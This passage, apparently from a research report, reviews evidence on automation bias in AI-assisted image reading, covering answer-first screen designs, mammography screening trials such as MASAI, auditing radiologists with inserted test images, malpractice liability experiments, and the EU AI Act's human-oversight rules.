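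With the map, 22 of the 32 participants said they usually made their own choice first and then checked it against the AI's. With the see-through view, participants said they often started from the AI's suggestion, and some said the view's realistic appearance made them trust it more. The map thus encouraged people to decide for themselves first without forcing them to.

Radiology software could still draw on a film despite this result, because an X-ray has no walking routes to misjudge. In the maze experiments, a path drawn on the maze reduced overreliance because people could see it cross a wall. Together, the two sets of findings suggest that an overlay helps when it shows people the evidence against the AI's output and harms when it hides that evidence or makes it harder to judge. A thin outline that the reader can switch off is therefore safer than a coloured patch over the suspected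 tumour. A marked copy beside a clean film might be safer still, but readers would have to match the two images.

Matsumoto and colleagues showed that boxes on chest X-rays draw the eye to a nodule, but they did not compare boxes on the X-ray itself with marks on a separate copy. Liu and colleagues' experiment showed that placing cues in the scene does not make up for a lack of time, but it can't show whether the see-through view would be less harmful without a deadline, because every trial had the same time limit.

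### Whether people will put up with the extra steps

Many of these designs require people to do something before they can accept an answer. Critics object that such steps annoy people and slow them down until they find a workaround. The evidence for annoyance is fairly good. Veterinary radiologists who answered first found the AI useful on 17% of images, compared with 36% for those who saw its output immediately. The gap grew from under 10 percentage points for the first five images to about 30 for the last five, so the dissatisfaction did not wear off with practice.

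The evidence that the steps slow people down is weaker. The judgement-first radiologists rated the AI's effect on their speed at 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.2 in the other group. Yet they spent a median of 139 seconds on each image, compared with 152 for the others. Reading times varied so much that the study could have missed a real difference, but it shows that people can feel slowed down without any measurable delay.

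Evidence from CT scans leaves it unclear how the timing of AI use affects reading time. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance in CT-Based Pulmonary Nodule* (Singh, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) combined studies of radiologists looking for lung nodules. Reading alone first and then using the AI took about 78 seconds longer per scan than reading without AI, while using the AI from the start saved about 11 seconds. Neither difference was statistically significant. The second estimate came from only two studies and is compatible with anything from eight minutes saved to eight minutes lost.

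Annoyance was milder in the meal-photo experiment. On a five-point scale, people rated the forcing designs as more complex than suggestions shown immediately (2.95 against 2.64), but no more difficult to work with. They were slightly less inclined to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78), though that difference could be due to chance. People who trusted the AI more and liked the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A hospital that chose its software by staff satisfaction could therefore choose a design that makes staff more likely to accept the AI's errors.

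None of these experiments followed people for months to see whether they began to bypass the steps, but some participants lost interest within a single session. One of Chen and colleagues' participants said, "I had already made my mind up by the third phase." A person can also comply with a judgement-first screen by entering any answer just to reveal the AI output.

Fogliato and colleagues suggest asking radiologists to write down their reasons when they disagree with the AI on a critical finding. This would make them reconsider, but it would also make agreeing the quicker choice, especially when the AI is wrong and the queue is long. Asking for a brief reason whether they agree or disagree would avoid that bias but require more writing. A less burdensome design would ask for a reason only on images where a wrong answer would do serious harm.

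Deadlines make these choices more important, because Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists moved somewhat further towards the AI's estimates under a countdown. The most practical combination for hurried work is probably one quick answer before the output appears, a clean view of the image and a well-tested uncertainty signal. No experiment described here has tested that combination. The evidence for the separate designs is as follows:

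| Design | How it is meant to work | Evidence on images | Time cost | When the AI is wrong | When the AI is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer before seeing the output | People form their own view first | Animal X-rays, mammograms and meal photos | None detected for animal X-rays; uncertain for CT scans | Animal X-rays: 66% correct, against 62% with the output shown from the start | Animal X-rays: 94% correct, against 96% |
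| Forcing designs combined: answer first, click or wait | People think before they can accept | Meal photos | Up to 30 seconds for the wait | 48% followed the AI, against 64% | Possibly a small loss |
| Show the output only when it disagrees | People see advice only when it could change their answer | Face matching | Unclear | People followed it less | People followed it less |
| Hide the output on some cases | People's own reading stays independent | Radiologists reading with and without AI | None for reading the output | The output can't mislead the reader | The reader loses its help |
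| Mark uncertain cases | People check where errors are most likely | Mammograms | Probably small | No separate result | No separate result |
| Score the explanation | People notice unsupported reasons | Photos that participants could not see | Probably small | People believed it 15.4 points less often | People rejected it 5.3 points less often |
| Put cues inside the scene instead of on a map | People need not match a map to their surroundings | Augmented reality in a building | About 1 second more per choice | People followed it about twice as often | People rejected good advice more often |

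## Organising the work around human review

A screen that prompts the reader for a first answer or marks doubtful cases helps only if the reader has time to use it. Employers largely set that time through the length of the reading list, the number of readers and how they divide the work between people and AI.

### Where the saved time goes

Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, timed three Swedish breast radiologists reading the mammograms of 758 women. The radiologists worked first without AI and, six weeks later, with a commercial program that marked and scored suspicious areas. As in ordinary Swedish screening, two radiologists read each mammogram separately. If either flagged it, two radiologists discussed whether to recall the woman for more tests. With AI, the average reading time fell by 38%, from 21 seconds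 to 13.

Timing stopped when the radiologist decided whether to flag the mammogram, so these times leave out describing the finding and writing the report. Practice may also have helped, because the AI session came second. The researchers mention an earlier study with longer readings, in which the average time rose from 63 seconds without AI to 72 with it.

If the saving is real, reading 171 mammograms would take 37 minutes at 13 seconds each, instead of an hour at 21 seconds. A department could spend the other 23 minutes on the 20 most doubtful mammograms, which would add more than a minute to each. Or it could lengthen the list to 277 mammograms an hour, but a radiologist who needed a minute for a difficult one would then have to hurry the rest. The 13-second average would act as a time limit, and pathologists moved somewhat further towards the AI's estimates when they worked against a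 countdown.

Health services mostly hope to use the time AI saves for other work. NHS England's announcement *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*, from November 2026, describes a trial with nearly 700,000 women that will test whether one specialist with AI can replace two for most mammograms. Any time saved would go to testing and treating patients. That may well be the best use of specialists' limited time, but it gives the remaining reader no extra time to check the AI.

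### Fewer false alarms and more missed cancers

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues also had the results of the original screening, from 2010 to 2013, for the same mammograms:

| | Original screening | Study without AI | Study with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, out of 379 | 232 (61%) | 307 (81%) | 284 (75%) | 261 (69%) |
| Healthy women cleared, out of 379 | 373 (98%) | 255 (67%) | 326 (86%) | 364 (96%) |

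With AI, sensitivity fell by 6 percentage points and specificity rose by 19, which the paper reports as a 7% relative decrease and a 28% relative increase. Both moved towards the AI's own figures.

With AI, the radiologists missed 39 cancers that they had found without it, and found 16 that they had missed without it. Having two readers did not prevent the 39 misses, perhaps because both saw the same AI output. If two people each miss 30% of the cancers that an AI overlooks, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss only 9%. If both are reassured when the AI leaves a cancer unmarked, they are more likely to miss the same cancers, and the second reader adds much less protection.

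The radiologists did not become worse overall at telling cancer from healthy tissue. Their *d′*, calculated from the rates at which they recalled women with and without cancer, rises from 1.33 without AI to 1.75 with it. They also became less ready to recall anyone. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues distinguish this kind of shift, in which readers adopt the AI's balance between misses and false alarms, from overreliance that increases mistakes of every kind. They suggest that a screening programme could use the shift deliberately, for example to make its radiologists' decisions more consistent. If so, whoever sets the AI's threshold also partly sets the radiologists' threshold, and should decide how many missed cancers are acceptable for each false alarm avoided.

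The study had no group that read the mammograms twice without AI, so it can't show how much the radiologists would have changed their minds anyway.

### What a list full of cancers does to readers

The largest differences in the table are between the original screening and the study without AI. Half of the women in the study had cancer, compared with fewer than one in 100 in ordinary screening. Nobody told the radiologists this, but Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think they gradually noticed and became more willing to flag a mammogram.

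Other differences may have contributed. The original readers were different people, and they knew about earlier biopsies and any symptoms the woman had reported. The study radiologists had neither this information nor earlier mammograms, which can show that an odd-looking area has been there for years.

Whatever the cause, the study radiologists recalled too many women without AI for a screening programme to be workable. They recalled about 3,300 of every 10,000 healthy women, while the original readers recalled about 160. Most of the false alarms that the AI helped remove would therefore not have occurred in ordinary screening. The AI might also lead radiologists to dismiss fewer cancers there, because radiologists who flag fewer faint signs have fewer correct suspicions to give up. In the study, they mostly changed their minds about mammograms they had rated mildly suspicious, and hardly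 ever about those they had rated highly suspicious.

The same problem can arise outside the laboratory if AI sorts mammograms into high-risk and low-risk lists. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues expect radiologists to flag more mammograms on the high-risk list and fewer on the low-risk one, so a hospital can't assume they will read either list as they would an unsorted one.

### Dividing the readings between people and AI

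In screening programmes where two radiologists read every mammogram, AI can replace one of them, sort the mammograms beforehand, or mark suspicious areas while a radiologist reads. The Swedish MASAI trial, mentioned earlier for finding more cancers with AI, combined sorting and marking. The AI's assessment determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and the radiologists also saw its marks.

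The final results appeared in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the group with two readers and no AI.

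The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI arrangement if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, which they did. The data do not establish that AI reduced interval cancers. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports that the AI arrangement cut the reading workload by 44%. If that refers to the number of readings, nearly nine in ten mammograms must have had one reader instead of two. The saving may not last, because the number of imaging examinations is rising by about 8% a year, according to the radiologist Fiona Gilbert in NDTV's *Can AI Detect Breast Cancer Earlier?*. If mammograms increased at that rate, a workload cut by 44% would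 return to its original level in about seven and a half years.

MASAI is strong evidence that this arrangement works for patients, but it measured outcomes, not how much radiologists relied on the AI. They could have achieved the same result by accepting almost everything, if the AI was good enough, or by correcting it often. A hospital that buys a different program can't tell from the trial whether its radiologists would catch that program's mistakes.

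The British EDITH trial should provide evidence on other arrangements. According to NDTV, in one group the AI will grade mammograms before the specialists see them, and in another it will examine them after the human assessment. Recruitment began on 23 November 2026, so there are no results yet.

Other proposals remove people from part of the work. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, discuss a Norwegian study of 30,724 past examinations. Its researchers calculated that having radiologists read only the scans the AI rated high-risk would reduce their reading by about 70% and miss 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. Nobody would oversee the AI's decisions on the other scans, more than 21,000 in this study. The calculation also can't show how radiologists would behave once the AI had removed most of the healthy women from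 their list.

In a French study covered by the same editorial, radiologists read the mammograms first, and AI then checks those they classed as normal or benign. The radiologists' first judgement is therefore independent of the AI, but they may come to ignore its alerts. If the AI falsely flagged 4% of healthy women, as the Swedish program did, it would produce about 400 false alerts for every 10,000 women the radiologists cleared. At the rate in MASAI's group without AI, about 18 of those 10,000 women would have an interval cancer, and the AI would not flag all of them.

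The studies differ in what they can show about human review:

| Study | What the AI does | Kind of study | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Determines the number of readers and marks suspicious places | Randomised trial | Outcomes only |
| EDITH | Grades mammograms before the human reading, or examines them after it | Prospective trial | No results yet |
| Norwegian study | Selects the scans that radiologists would read | Calculation from past scans | Outcomes only |
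| Al-Bazzaz and colleagues | Marks suspicious places during the reading | Reader study | Outcomes and changes of mind |

### Recording how people respond

Hospitals can't wait for patient outcomes to find out whether radiologists are overrelying on AI. At the rate in MASAI's AI group, a hospital that screened 20,000 women a year would see about 31 interval cancers, some up to two years after screening. Even with more than 50,000 women in each group, MASAI's results were compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more.

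Recording how people respond to the AI is quicker. The software can save the radiologist's first answer, the AI output, the final answer and the time of each. Fogliato and colleagues recorded veterinary radiologists' answers this way. To save time in daily work, a hospital could ask for a first answer on only a random sample of images, although readers may take more care on those images. If the AI output is always on the screen from the start, the record can show only whether the person agreed with it in the end, which is weak evidence of reliance.

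A hospital can easily misinterpret radiologists' changes of mind unless it also knows whether the AI was right. In the Swedish study, the radiologist who gave all the second readings withdrew 102 of 251 flags in the session with AI, while the two who shared the first reading withdrew 66 of 321. Of the second reader's withdrawals, 69% were correct, compared with 62% of the others', a difference that could be due to chance. A manager who saw only the number of withdrawals might conclude that the second reader deferred too much.

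Even that percentage would be misleading in ordinary screening. If one woman in 100 had cancer and the second reader behaved the same way, 99.5% of the withdrawals would be correct because almost everyone is healthy. The share of cancers lost is more useful. The second reader withdrew correct flags on 32 of the 379 cancers, or 8%, and the first readers on 25, or 7%.

Hospitals also learn the right answer sooner for some cases than for others. When radiologists recall a woman, she has further tests within weeks. If a radiologist drops a suspicion because the AI found nothing, the woman goes home, and a missed cancer may come to light only years later. Early figures will therefore make false alarms look more important than missed cancers. To correct this, the hospital could ask another radiologist to reread a sample of the dropped cases without seeing the AI output.

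### Inserting images with known answers

Airports have a faster way to test their staff. Software projects the image of a weapon onto the X-ray of a real bag, records whether the screener reports it, then reveals that it was a test. A hospital could similarly add old mammograms with confirmed cancers to the day's list, as long as the software removed them before anyone contacted a patient.

These mammograms can test oversight only if they include some that the AI got wrong. A screener who finds a projected gun that the software also flagged may just be following the software. Past cancers that the hospital's own program missed would make the best test.

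The Swedish results suggest that inserting test images could distort the behaviour they are meant to measure. If radiologists normally find 5 cancers in 1,000 mammograms, adding 10 test images showing cancer triples the number of cancers on the list. Readers who notice may become more willing to flag a mammogram. That could help them find real cancers, but they could also recall more healthy women, and their test scores would overstate how well they read an ordinary list. The shift would probably be much smaller than in the Swedish study, where half the women had cancer. The hospital could measure it by comparing recall rates in weeks with and without test images.

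A cancer can serve as a test only if someone eventually found it, so the collection of test images leaves out cancers that nobody has detected. Readers may also recognise test images that come from an older scanner or have no earlier mammograms attached, and then search them more carefully.

Each person will see only a small number of inserted cancers. If a radiologist finds 14 of 20 that the AI missed, the 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate runs from about 46% to 88%. That range is too wide to rank individuals, but a department could pool the results to see whether its readers as a group miss more cancers when the AI has missed them.

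Instructors could also use the failures that such monitoring uncovers in their teaching. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, recommends that trainees discuss cases the AI got wrong and sometimes interpret an image before seeing the AI's answer. She worries about "never-skilling", in which trainees never develop an ability because AI has always done the difficult part. Wu argues for these methods but does not test them, and she calls for research on how AI affects trainees' learning and independence.

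### How liability can reward deference

An employer may want radiologists to overrule the AI when they have good reason, but radiologists also have to consider how a court would view that decision. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), an Axios article from November, describes mock-juror experiments by Michael Bernstein and colleagues. In one case, a radiologist missed a brain bleed on a CT scan, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, the radiologist missed a lung cancer, and the patient died.

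When the AI had flagged what the radiologist missed, 72.9% of jurors favoured the patient's side in the first case and 78.7% did in the second. Jurors were less likely to do so when the AI, like the radiologist, had found nothing wrong.

A radiologist who doubts an AI flag therefore has a personal reason to order another test, because the radiologist would bear much of the blame for dismissing a correct flag but little of the cost of a needless scan, which falls mostly on the patient and the insurer. Bernstein warns of such "defensive medicine" in the article. The radiologists in his chest X-ray study had shown a slight tendency toward this when they expected the AI's label to stay on file.

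Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they learned the AI's error rate, which can make ignoring a flag seem more reasonable. In the earlier brain scan example, only about one flagged patient in ten would have an aneurysm, so a careful radiologist would have to dismiss most flags.

How a hospital organises the reading may also matter to jurors. In March 2026, Penn State announced another experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, in which 282 mock jurors considered a hypothetical malpractice case. Nearly 75% faulted the radiologist who had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. If the two groups were equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 11 to 33 percentage points.

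Reading first without AI reduced overreliance in some experiments, and this evidence suggests it could also protect radiologists in court. But more than half of the jurors still faulted the radiologist who had looked twice, and a second look takes time that the hospital may have planned to save. AJMC (2026), a health care news outlet, points out that the experiment can't predict real verdicts. It is also unknown whether a second reading would reduce blame when the AI had also missed the abnormality.

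Recording first and final answers could affect behaviour in a similar way. The records would let a hospital find overreliance, but they might also show a court that a radiologist had seen a tumour and then dismissed it after the AI found nothing. Radiologists who fear this may prefer not to record a first answer, or may avoid changing it.

Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, reports that the American Medical Association called for laws to protect doctors when AI products harm patients despite being used as intended. The association also wants hospitals and vendors to be responsible for harmful errors if they require doctors to use a particular product, and it wants AI companies to disclose performance data.

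In an Alabama case over a heart-screening tool, the developer avoided liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. The association's proposal would make this defence less useful, but the proposal's effect on oversight would depend on the details. A law that protected doctors who followed a wrong output, but not those who overruled an output for good reasons, would give doctors even more reason to defer to the tool. Disclosing error rates is less likely to have this effect, because it can help a doctor justify either choice.

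### What EU law requires of human overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
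- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely

The article adds a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can exempt police, border, migration and asylum authorities. Two people who have both seen the system's answer may make the same mistake, so the protection depends on how independently they check.

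According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, an organisation using the AI must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep the logs the system generates for at least six months. Those logs need not include what a radiologist thought before seeing the output, and some missed cancers take longer than six months to appear.

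Neither article sets a minimum time per image or a limit on overreliance. Article 26 lets organisations arrange their own staff and resources, so it is unclear whether "necessary support" includes enough time to check. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law, by focusing on developers, neglects design and context as causes of automation bias. The experiments on deadlines support this concern, because a reader can know about automation bias and still lack the time to search the image.

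These duties do not yet apply. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the starting date for high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as remote identification, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The law firm Cooley names medical devices among these products, so most radiology software falls under the later date.

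Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which set the new dates, a high-risk system already on the market must comply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, whether or not their design changes. The Commission may also limit particular duties for a product if its safety rules already give equivalent protection, so the oversight rules for medical AI could still change before they take effect.
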